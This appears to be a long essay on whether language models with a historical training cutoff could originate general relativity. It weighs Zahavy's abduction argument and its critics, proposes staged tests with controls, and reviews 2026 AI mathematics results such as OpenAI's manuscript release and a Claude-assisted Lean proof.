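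Testers could also draw questions from the problems that physicists of the period listed as unsolved, including those whose best proposed solutions failed. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists said they had confirmed it before Robert Wood showed the following year that it didn't exist. A model given a summary of the early reports should doubt them. Such questions would serve the same purpose as the scene with ordinary physics in Yang and Wang's simulated room, where a model that reported altered laws was making them up. They would also let testers count how many of a model's bold ideas are wrong, which matters as much as whether it proposes relativity.

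## The argument that language models cannot take Einstein's step, and the replies

To get both Uranus and Mercury right, a model has to know when to propose a new planet and when to propose a new theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy argues that today's language models could not have proposed general relativity, however much physics they had read. He also thinks a model could probably have worked out the theory if given Einstein's starting assumptions. If he is right on both points, a model in a cutoff test would fail at finding those assumptions.

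### From experience to axioms

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, a curved line jumps from sense experience up to the axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Logic then leads from the axioms down to statements that people can check against experience.

He uses a classification from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to say what kind of thinking the jump is. Deduction applies a known rule to a known case, as when an astronomer uses Newton's law and the positions of the other planets to calculate where Uranus should be. Induction finds a rule in many cases and their results, as when someone finds Kepler's third law in a table of distances and periods. Abduction infers something that would explain a surprising result. For example, Uranus was not where the calculation put it, so Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet.

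Le Verrier kept Newton's law and added an object of a familiar kind. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do this sort of abduction, choosing among known types of explanation as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

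Zahavy argues by elimination. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the measurements almost perfectly and left hardly any error to learn from. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks worked through imagined physical sensation in Einstein's case. Einstein pictured what a person would feel while falling or in an accelerating elevator. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step because they have only text.

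Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, a program that predicts how a physical scene will change. Video generators such as Google's Veo only continue a scene. Genie, another Google system, lets a user act inside the scene, so a future version might let an AI cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and has since said publicly that larger versions of current systems may prove him wrong.

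### Was there really no error to learn from?

Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and Newton's theory was off by 43. Zahavy is right that a program that adjusted formulas to reduce its average error would have gained almost nothing by changing Newton's theory, and that adding a small planet would have removed that error.

But a language model is trained to reduce its errors in predicting text, not orbits, and the physicists of 1906 wrote about Mercury, the ether and the speed of gravity whether or not the discrepancies were large. After training, the model can also look for contradictions between theories. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI might find such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program, but says that finding it is different from fixing it.

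The history supports him. A program that only looked for contradictions would have accepted one of the many repairs to Newton's theory of gravity that satisfied other physicists. To reject them all, as Einstein did, it would have needed a reason to treat as exact Galileo's rule that all bodies fall at the same rate, and treating it as exact is a judgement about which regularities matter.

### What the elevator thought experiment needed

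Part of the equivalence principle follows from older physics. If a person falls inside a closed box and lets go of a coin, the coin and the box both accelerate downwards at g, so the coin's acceleration relative to the box is

g − g = 0

and the coin floats. In a box that accelerates upwards at g, far from any planet, every released coin appears to fall at g. Newton had published the general result in 1687, as a corollary to his laws of motion. It says that bodies which all accelerate equally in the same direction move among themselves as if they were not accelerating.

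Einstein added the claim that the match holds for all of physics, including light and clocks, which Newton's corollary does not imply. His step was therefore a decision to extend a known result about moving bodies to the rest of physics. It is less obvious that making this decision requires having a physical body.

Having a body didn't guarantee the first part either. In Jules Verne's *Around the Moon*, published decades before Einstein's insight, the travellers become weightless only at the point where the pulls of the Earth and Moon balance. In reality they would float for the whole journey, because they and their capsule would be falling together. A vintage model trained on Verne would learn his mistake, but also Newton's corollary.

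World models would have trouble with the part Einstein added. Light crosses an elevator three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second, and in that time it falls about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton. No video could teach a model that light falls. A simulator could include the effect only if its developers had already decided how gravity affects light. If they had programmed light to ignore gravity, a ray would bend in the accelerating elevator but stay straight in the one standing on Earth, violating the equivalence principle.

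Training a model on video would also make a cutoff harder to enforce. Film of astronauts floating in orbit, which did not exist in 1907, shows quite directly Einstein's "happiest thought", that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight.

Language models seem to be weak at imagining mechanical systems. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave models diagrams of pulley systems written as code and asked how much each system multiplied a person's pull. The models did somewhat better than chance, but apparently relied partly on counting the pulleys. This is evidence for part of Zahavy's diagnosis, though it concerns models from 2025 and doesn't show that text alone can never teach the skill. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, treats language models as a special case of world models and rejects a sharp division between the two.

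### Planck's step and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree that language models can't make the jump, but they don't think the reason is that models lack a body. Their example is Planck, who reached his energy units without imagining any sensation.

They are right that Planck's step didn't require a body. He started from a formula that had failed, not, as they say, from a prediction of infinite energy, but fitting curves and counting arrangements of energy don't require a body either. But the real history makes Planck a poor match for Einstein, because Planck had data that clearly contradicted the existing formula. The other half of Zahavy's argument was that Einstein had no such data.

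In place of a body, Balani and Panda propose that a system can invent a new axiom only if being wrong costs it something physical. They write this as

∂E/∂ε > 0

where E is the physical cost of a computation and ε is the size of the error in its answer. A language model uses the same energy to write a wrong sentence as a right one. They also argue that its uncertainty doesn't reflect its mistakes. In tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered every question about established results correctly but only 17% of those that required reasoning well outside its training. The entropy of its output, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, was almost the same in both cases.

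The measurements are a warning that a model may be as confident in a bad theory as in a good one. The proposed law is less convincing. Balani and Panda prove that a model's entropy depends only on its parameters, its temperature setting and its input text, and conclude that entropy can't depend on whether the question is familiar. That doesn't follow, because an unfamiliar question is a different input text and could produce a different entropy.

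Errors can also carry a penalty for current systems in this sense. Zhao and colleagues' models used more energy whenever they retried a failed program, but the retries didn't help Qwen3-4B-Thinking recover any more algorithms. Such a penalty alone evidently doesn't produce a new idea, although Balani and Panda claim only that it is necessary. They have not tested their predictions about systems built to have one.

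### One object under two names

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that physical experience can lead to new hypotheses but denies that it is always necessary. He focuses on "identity abduction", the proposal that two separately developed structures are really the same. To count, the proposal must not come from the prompt, must specify exactly how the structures correspond, and must have a consequence that someone can check afterwards.

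His example comes from July 2026. He gave Claude Fable 5 a figure from a model of gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind, and told it to search the web for similar-looking images and see whether their sources suggested improvements. Claude noticed that the figure used the drawing conventions of maps of distorted galaxy images. It then proposed that the memory model had the same mathematics as a standard method for turning such distortions into a map of mass. In both, a pattern on a sphere is multiplied, up to a constant, by

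(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)

where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. The factor is zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so both methods lose the same broadest patterns.

Farmer cautions that one case shows little. A person supplied the search strategy, the first checks took place in the same workflow as the proposal, and nobody has replicated the result independently. The two fields have long shared much of their mathematics, so Claude may have known of the link indirectly. Farmer has designed a 30-figure benchmark, DAB-30, which includes misleading lookalikes and gives credit for declining to answer, but he reports no results from it yet.

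Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an identity abduction, because Einstein recognised inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity. This is appealing, but in Farmer's example both sides of Claude's proposed identity already had worked-out equations, so a computer could check the match. In 1907 Einstein had no theory of gravity and light to check his proposal against.

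### Feynman's route

In a reply to Zahavy that Balani and Panda summarise, Zheng-Xin Yong points out that Einstein's way of reaching general relativity was not the only one. In lectures at Caltech in 1962–63, Richard Feynman imagined scientists on Venus who knew modern particle physics but had never noticed gravity. They discover that large masses attract each other weakly and ask what kind of field could be responsible. Their situation is much like that of a model tested after unlearning gravity.

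In quantum field theory, the spin of the particle that carries a force determines much about that force. Gravity has unlimited range, which suggests that its particle has no mass, but we still need to determine the particle's spin. The table gives the consequences of each choice of spin, in terms of the field's values at each point of space and time.

| Field | Do masses attract? | Bending of starlight (arcseconds) | Mercury's extra drift (arcseconds per century) |
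|---|---|---|---|
| Spin 0: one number | yes | 0 | −7 |
| Spin 1: four numbers, as in electromagnetism | no, they repel | – | – |
| Spin 2: ten numbers, without the field's own energy | yes | 1.75 | 57 |
| Spin 2, with the field's own energy | yes | 1.75 | 43 |

The last two rows differ because energy is a source of gravity and a gravitational field has energy of its own. In outline, the equation has to be

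(change in the field) = κ × (energy of matter + energy of the field)

Adding the field's energy changes the equation, which changes the field's energy, so each correction requires another. The full series of corrections adds up to Einstein's equations. Steven Weinberg showed in the 1960s that a massless spin-2 particle has to interact with all forms of energy in the same way, so on this route the equivalence principle is a result rather than an assumption.

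This weakens the premise that nobody could deduce Einstein's axioms, because an axiom in one version of a theory can be a theorem in another. But Feynman's imaginary scientists start from quantum field theory, which itself took several jumps, so his route moves the jump without removing it.

This route was also unavailable to anyone working before 1915. Physicists introduced spin in 1925, developed quantum field theory in the late 1920s and worked out the equations for a free spin-2 particle only in 1939. A model with a 1911 cutoff could not deduce anything from them.

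A version of this route without quanta was arguably available. By 1911 Max von Laue had described the energy, momentum and pressure of matter with a table of ten independent numbers, which is the source that a spin-2 field needs. A searcher could have tried fields of one, four and ten numbers in turn. James Clerk Maxwell had already found in the 1860s that the four-number kind, a theory of gravity modelled on electromagnetism, went wrong. Mercury's orbit would then have ruled out the one-number theory and shown that the simplest ten-number theory predicted 14 arcseconds per century too much precession, which would have given the searcher a measured error to correct.

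Nobody took this route, and it looks easier now than it would have in 1911. A searcher would have had to see why adding more numbers was worthwhile, then work through a long series of corrections without knowing that their sum was simple. Stanley Deser did not publish a compact way to sum the corrections until 1970. Still, current AI systems do this kind of systematic work comparatively well. A judge in a cutoff test should accept a theory that a model reaches this way, even if the model never mentions Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

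### Do language models only seem to abduce?

Floridi and his colleagues think that language models assemble hypotheses from explanations people have already written. They say the models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance", phrases that Balani and Panda quote. In a related paper, Floridi and his colleagues argue that the words a model uses already had meaning from human experience, so the model never has to connect them to the world itself.

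This may be true of how models work, but it doesn't by itself mean that they will fail. If a model trained only on text from before 1907 proposed that gravity slows clocks, and the other checks ruled out leakage, it would still have made the proposal, however philosophers described the process. The view does predict that models will do worse on problems that are less like those people have already explained in writing, and there is some evidence of this.

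A 2025 benchmark by Sun and Saparov, also described by Balani and Panda, tested whether models could find hypotheses that were both correct and simple in invented worlds. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in more complex ones, even after reinforcement learning. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested whether models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour, and its title suggests that they notice the signs more readily than the cause.

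Models have not clearly mastered induction either, although Zahavy says they have. Jin, Zhang and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that models have limited ability to infer hidden rules from a few examples, and that step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes them worse at it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted orbits well but did not apply Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to related physics problems. It had learned to continue the orbits without learning the law behind them, roughly as Kepler described the planets' orbits without having Newton's law of gravitation.

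The most direct test of the jump gives a more favourable result. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) wrote puzzles in which the natural way to complete some data breaks a stated rule. In the simplest, a hidden set contains an unknown number of objects, one of them marked. An operation rearranges the objects but always leaves the marked one in place, and doing it twice restores the original order. From this information alone, the natural answer is a set of one object. The puzzle then adds that the operation must move something and that the set has at most three objects. The only solution is three objects, with the two unmarked ones swapping places.

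In 13,300 attempts, 14 models gave the natural but forbidden answer once. On the main set of puzzles, three commercial models gave that answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra rules, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. So the models had a default answer and gave it up when the rules excluded it.

This is good evidence that models can give up a default, but the correct answer follows from the rules, so solving the puzzle is largely deduction. Shi and colleagues say that they supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and that Einstein had to propose those himself. The default was also weak, because a preference for one object in an abstract puzzle is easier to give up than Newtonian physics, which Zhang's models kept returning to in invented worlds.

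### Bold guesses and false ones

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's ability to state true things it has never read comes from facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which they call monofacts. If 200 of 1,000 statements in a sample appear only once, the chance that the next statement will be new is about 20%, by an estimate that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. A model that reflects its data well should put a similar share of its probability on statements it hasn't seen, and any discovery it makes must be among those statements.

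The researchers trained models on data sets with different shares of monofacts, then asked for chemical formulas with given properties or changes to DNA that would produce a given activity. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff. In both model families they tried, models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries. This supports the view that language models can go beyond their training text, although the researchers had fixed the type of answer in advance.

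The theory also gives the price of bold guessing. If the model's untested but plausible statements have a probability p of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements among them is

p / (1 − p)

At p = 1/2 there is one false statement for each discovery, and at p = 1/1,000 there are 999. For a new chemical formula, p might be near 1/2, but for a new theory of gravity in 1907 it was surely much closer to 1/1,000, if not lower. In practice, it is hard to distinguish Zahavy's claim that a language model cannot make the jump from the claim that it can do so only very rarely and with a great many wrong theories.

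The result may also matter to anyone building a vintage model. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory, paraphrases of a fact count as the same statement, so Evans's plan to rewrite old documents many times would leave fewer monofacts (facts that appear only once). They found that repeated training weakened the link between monofacts and discoveries. Nobody has tested this on historical text.

### A test with the axioms withheld and then supplied

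If Zahavy is right, a model should fail to come up with the axioms but succeed at the derivation once it has them. A test with one question and one score can't show this, because a model that fails might have been stuck at either stage. A tester could separate the stages by giving different amounts of help to copies of the same model, with a cutoff at the end of 1906.

| Stage | What the model gets | What it has to produce | Zahavy's argument predicts |
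|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity | a principle that covers light and clocks as well as falling bodies | failure |
| Choose | the same, with ten candidate principles in period wording | the equivalence principle, with reasons | probably success |
| Derive | the equivalence principle, the mathematics of curved spaces, and the requirement to match Newton's law for weak gravity | field equations that give 43 arcseconds for Mercury and 1.75 for starlight | success |

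The middle stage tests a kind of abduction that he reportedly accepts language models can do. A random choice in that stage would be right 10% of the time. In the first stage, the judge should require a claim about light or clocks, since a model could take the part about falling bodies from Newton. The tester should also count every principle the model proposes, right or wrong.

At the last stage, testers should give some copies of the model a false starting point, such as Nordström's assumptions. A model that derives its answer from those assumptions should reach his predictions, not Einstein's. If it still reports 43 arcseconds for Mercury, the number came from leaked text or from astronomers' earlier measurements, and its success with Einstein's assumptions is weaker evidence that it can derive the answer.

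The tester could check the proposed remedy by giving some copies of the model an interactive simulator for the first stage. The simulator would have to use physics from before 1907 and let the model choose how to treat light. If those copies proposed the equivalence principle more often than copies with the same computing budget and no simulator, the result would support Zahavy's view on physical experience. If both groups proposed it equally often, the result would favor Farmer and Yong.

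It is hard to find a model that can pass the last stage. GPT-1900 is too weak, as its answer to the elevator prompt showed, and Talkie very likely is too. If a model can't work with the axioms when it has them, we can't use it to test whether it could have proposed them. For now, testers could try the three stages on modern models in invented worlds. Zhang's results there already fit the prediction poorly, because his models often found the rules and then miscalculated what followed from them.

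## What a pass or a failure would show

Suppose a model with a 1906 cutoff proposed the equivalence principle and the testers recorded a pass. What that is worth depends on the ratio used earlier to compare a discoverer, which can work out a new theory, with a reciter, which can only repeat what it has read:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | discoverer) / P(result | reciter)

The table shows how a pass or a failure changes the odds that the model is a discoverer, at two levels of leakage. A discoverer's 30% chance of passing is an assumption made for illustration.

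| Result | If a reciter passes 5% of the time | If a reciter passes 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | odds × 6 | odds × 1.5 |
| Failure | odds × 0.74 | odds × 0.88 |

An initial estimate of 5% that the model is a discoverer should rise to 24% after a pass in the first column, but only to 7% after a pass in the second. A failure would lower it to a little under 4%.

Nobody has measured either rate for a historical model. The reciter's rate is harder to estimate, because tests on dated events can miss a few leaked pages about one theory. A tester who thinks leakage is equally likely to be trivial (a 1% pass rate) or serious (20%) has to use the average, 10.5%. A pass then multiplies the odds by 30/10.5, or about 2.9. Like leakage, help from the prompt raises the reciter's rate.

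Testing more targets would help a lot. If a model attempted ten unrelated discoveries and reached three, the figures in the first column would multiply the odds by 6³ × 0.74⁷, or about 25. Ten failures would cut the odds to about a twentieth. But this arithmetic assumes that the ten results are independent, and leakage tends to affect several targets at once. One misdated encyclopedia from the 1920s could describe relativity, light quanta and the structure of the atom, and three passes that came from it would provide about as much evidence as one.

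### Why a failure says so little

Thirty percent is a generous pass rate for a discoverer. Probably a thousand or more academic physicists in the 1900s had the same published evidence as Einstein, and nearly all of them would have failed Hassabis's test. If a discoverer as good as a typical physics professor then passed once in 1,000 attempts and a reciter never passed, a failure would multiply the odds that the model is a discoverer by 0.999.

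Almost no human could pass the Einstein test, which makes it a strange test of general intelligence. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was the great exception among humans, so a pass would define superintelligence, not AGI. El País' column *El test de Einstein* (2026) asks what a machine's success would leave for the rest of us, who couldn't have passed either. Hassabis can answer Musk that he defines AGI by all the cognitive abilities humans have, and at least one human had this one. But on that definition, a system could fail the test and still match almost every person alive.

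The models are also small. GPT-1900, with 3 billion parameters, was almost certain to fail whether or not language models can originate theories, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether they can. Post-training may also hold a model back. Shalyt and colleagues point out that developers train language models to favour the plausible consensus, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to the experts of its day. A vintage model might therefore produce the right idea more often before post-training.

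Finally, the judge may be wrong. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, only 12 contained a real physics mistake. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers or graders who rejected correct work. One model's score on the CritPt benchmark went from about 32% to 94.4%, but the two scores aren't comparable because the second covers only the 54 questions left after the audit and allows four tries at each.

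Those were modern questions with answers that people could check. A theory of gravity written in the vocabulary of 1906 would be much easier to misjudge. If a judge wrongly rejected half of all correct answers, regardless of who gave them, the factor for a pass would stay at 6, but the factor for a failure would rise from 0.74 to 0.87.

### A thousand answers and who picks one

A model that states the right idea once in 1,000 samples has not discovered it unless it can tell that answer from the other 999. Shalyt and colleagues write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". They think AI systems lack the judgement to tell which new ideas are worth the effort. They note that top physicists rarely write this judgement down, so a model has little to learn it from.

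If a person who knows relativity reads the 1,000 answers and picks out the good one, that person contributes

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

of information. This is as much as the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, and a physicist of 1907 had nobody to ask. A picker who doesn't know the answer does much worse. Suppose an informed reader of the period would accept 90% of correct theories and only 1% of wrong ones, which would be very good judgement. From the 1,000 answers this reader would keep about ten wrong theories and, most of the time, the right one. Any theory in the pile would have about an 8% chance of being correct.

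Physicists have to choose among the remaining ideas by calculation and experiment, both of which are slow. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics and let them choose a topic and draft a paper together. The draft took hours to produce but weeks of human work to check. In the same article, the physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack scientific taste.

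A fair rule would let the system write as many private drafts as its computing budget allows but submit only one answer per run. The testers would set the number of runs beforehand and report how many of the submitted answers were correct. A system that generated 1,000 theories and submitted the correct one would deserve full credit, since Einstein also discarded theories, including his own 1913 theory.

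Testers could measure separately whether a model can propose the correct theory and whether it can recognize it. To test recognition, they could put the correct theory, worded as it would have been at the time, among 19 of the model's own wrong answers and ask the model to rank all 20. Guessing would put the correct theory first 5% of the time. A model that ranked it first in most runs but never proposed it would be useful for evaluating other people's ideas.

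Selection also happens after the runs, when someone decides what to report. According to the website AI Productivity, Hla's model occasionally produced the statement that "light is made up of definite quantities of energy". That is closer to Planck's and Einstein's ideas than "disconnected parts" was. But without a count of the other answers, a reader can't tell whether "occasionally" means one in ten or one in 1,000.

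### Controls

Several controls would make a result easier to interpret. Each deals with a different way in which the test can mislead.

| Control | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| A modern twin of the same size, given the same prompts | that the model failed because it was too small to handle the theory at all |
| Prompts about period theories that proved false | that the model passed because it always says the accepted theory is wrong |
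| Graded hints in a fixed order | that two very different failures look the same |
| Written marking rules, deposited before the first run | that judges adjust the standard after reading the answers |
| Blind marking, with real period texts mixed in | that judges read modern physics into old words |
| One submission per run and a fixed number of runs | that someone who knows the answer does the choosing |

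If the modern twin can explain the target, as in the comparison suggested for Talkie, the testers have ruled out only the possibility that the vintage model was too small to repeat the theory. A model big enough to recite relativity could still be much too small to discover it, because inventing a theory takes more ability than repeating it.

The false theories matter most when a model passes. Testers could write ten prompts in the same style, each about a conflict between a measurement and an accepted theory, including five in which the accepted theory survived. N-rays could be one of these five. A model that rejects the accepted theory in four of them has shown a habit of rejecting accepted theories, so its rejection of Newton is almost no evidence that it can rediscover a breakthrough.

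Evans's suggestion of counting hints would turn a yes-or-no result into a measurement. For a 1906 cutoff, a historian might prepare a series of hints. The first would be to look again at falling bodies, the next to treat Galileo's rule as exact, and a later one to compare a falling person with one who floats far from any star. The last would be Einstein's elevator. A model that needs only the first hint is much closer to the discovery than one that needs the elevator, yet both would fail a test without hints. Counting hints also helps with the problem of small models, because it shows whether larger models need fewer. If the number stayed the same while the models grew tenfold, that would be better evidence for a real barrier than any single failure.

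To check the blind marking, the testers could give the judges passages by physicists who never accepted relativity, reworded to match the model's style. If the judges pass them, the marking is too loose.

### What a pass would mean

Hassabis would take a pass as a sign of general intelligence. A Substack essay on his proposal, *Why the best AGI proposal of the decade is asking the wrong question*, denies this. It compares a passing system to a lookup table that maps the physics of 1911 to general relativity. The table would give the right equations with no understanding, and the test checks only the equations. The essay argues that Einstein's achievement was the ten years of wrong turns, physical intuition and collaboration that produced the equations.

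But the entries in a lookup table have to come from somewhere. If the entry for general relativity came from later text, the essay's objection is about leakage, which the controls above address. If the system worked out the entry itself from earlier physics, it made the discovery. The essay also concedes that Einstein couldn't fully reconstruct how he made the discovery, and physicists credit him based on his papers.

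The essay makes a stronger point when it says that a single correct output shows little about whether the system can use the theory. Testers could check this with follow-up questions, such as whether gravity can travel as waves, what happens to a spinning top in orbit, or how a clock on a mountain compares with one in a valley. A system that was only repeating one leaked paragraph would soon run out of answers, while one that had worked out the theory should be able to extend it, perhaps with mistakes.

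The most informative follow-up is to ask the model for a numerical prediction. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. By that standard, a model with a 1906 cutoff should get more credit for deriving the 1.75 arcseconds by which the Sun bends starlight, which nobody had measured, than for deriving the known 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained precession in Mercury's orbit. But a single later page leaked into the training data could supply the 1.75 figure, so the judges would have to check the derivation line by line.

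Shalyt and colleagues consider what it would mean if AI systems could rediscover old theories, or find simple laws in artificial worlds, but produced nothing comparable about the real world today. They suggest that the obstacle might then lie partly in physics, because the remaining theories might be too complicated or beyond any experiment we can do. That would be valuable to learn, but hindsight could produce the same pattern. The person writing a historical prompt knows which problem had a solution, and nobody can write such a prompt about quantum gravity. A model that passed only because of that help would rediscover general relativity and fail on today's problems, even if they were no harder than past ones.

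Researchers could separate these explanations by using equally neutral prompts to test models on discoveries from different decades, such as light quanta (1905), the Dirac equation (1928) and the Higgs mechanism (1964). If physics has become harder, the pass rate should fall for later discoveries. A steady fall would be fairly convincing evidence, because later cutoffs give developers more text to train on, and the resulting better models should otherwise pass more often.

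A present-day success can also take years to recognise. The eclipse test of general relativity came four years after the theory. A person or a machine might already have produced a correct theory of quantum gravity that no experiment can distinguish from its rivals.

### Open problems as rival evidence

The essay's preferred test is a discovery with no known answer to check it against. Mathematics has provided many such discoveries since the summer of 2026, and they are the main alternative to historical tests as evidence that machines can originate ideas.

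On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 papers close to his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a computer-checked proof in Lean.

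Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof by late November. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the others to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve.

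Those failures matter for the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for 5% of the rest. Then 185 of its 485 apparent proofs, or 38%, would be false. Willison (2026) had raised a similar point in August, when OpenAI announced ten solved problems without saying how many others it had tried and failed to solve.

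Once a result has passed Lean, it doesn't matter how many attempts it took. Lean is not given the answer in advance, and it rejects a false proof however persuasive it sounds. Physics has no equivalent way to pick out the correct attempt. But Lean certifies only the statement it is given. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced in September, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet check the proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem that OpenAI claimed in October, because the company is withholding all 1,147 pages.

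The most thoroughly checked result came from a rival company, Anthropic. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge says that he steered the search towards certain approaches and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

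Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is far stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any historical test has produced, because there was no finished proof for a model to recite.

Testing models on open problems does not fully prevent leakage. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the solutions were already in the literature, and the model had found papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Leakage from unpublished work is harder to rule out. Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI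 had used their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. A historical test at least has a fixed body of text that someone could search for leaks.

The proofs also test a different ability from the one Hassabis asked about. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and Lean checks whether a proof follows from fixed axioms. As Shalyt and colleagues note, Lean can't show that the axioms need replacing. If a system that can only solve other people's problems had a 10% chance of proving the hypothesis, and one that can also invent frameworks had a 15% chance, a proof would multiply the odds that the system can invent frameworks by only 1.5. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

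This assessment could change if the model itself posed some of the questions in the October release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected it had, because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't reply to the magazine on this point and has not published its prompts. If they are right, the model is already something like the machine Hassabis asked for, one that could propose interesting conjectures, and the prompts would be better evidence of originality than the proofs.

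A design called First Proof falls between the historical test and the open problem. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had already solved, at least a couple of which had been open for years, and AI developers attempted them. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts. The contributors can mark the answers against their own, as in a historical test, and the model can be as large as its developers like, because it needs no cutoff. Physicists could do the same with unannounced results. But people who have just found a solution still know which question to ask, and few groups have an unannounced new theory of gravity.
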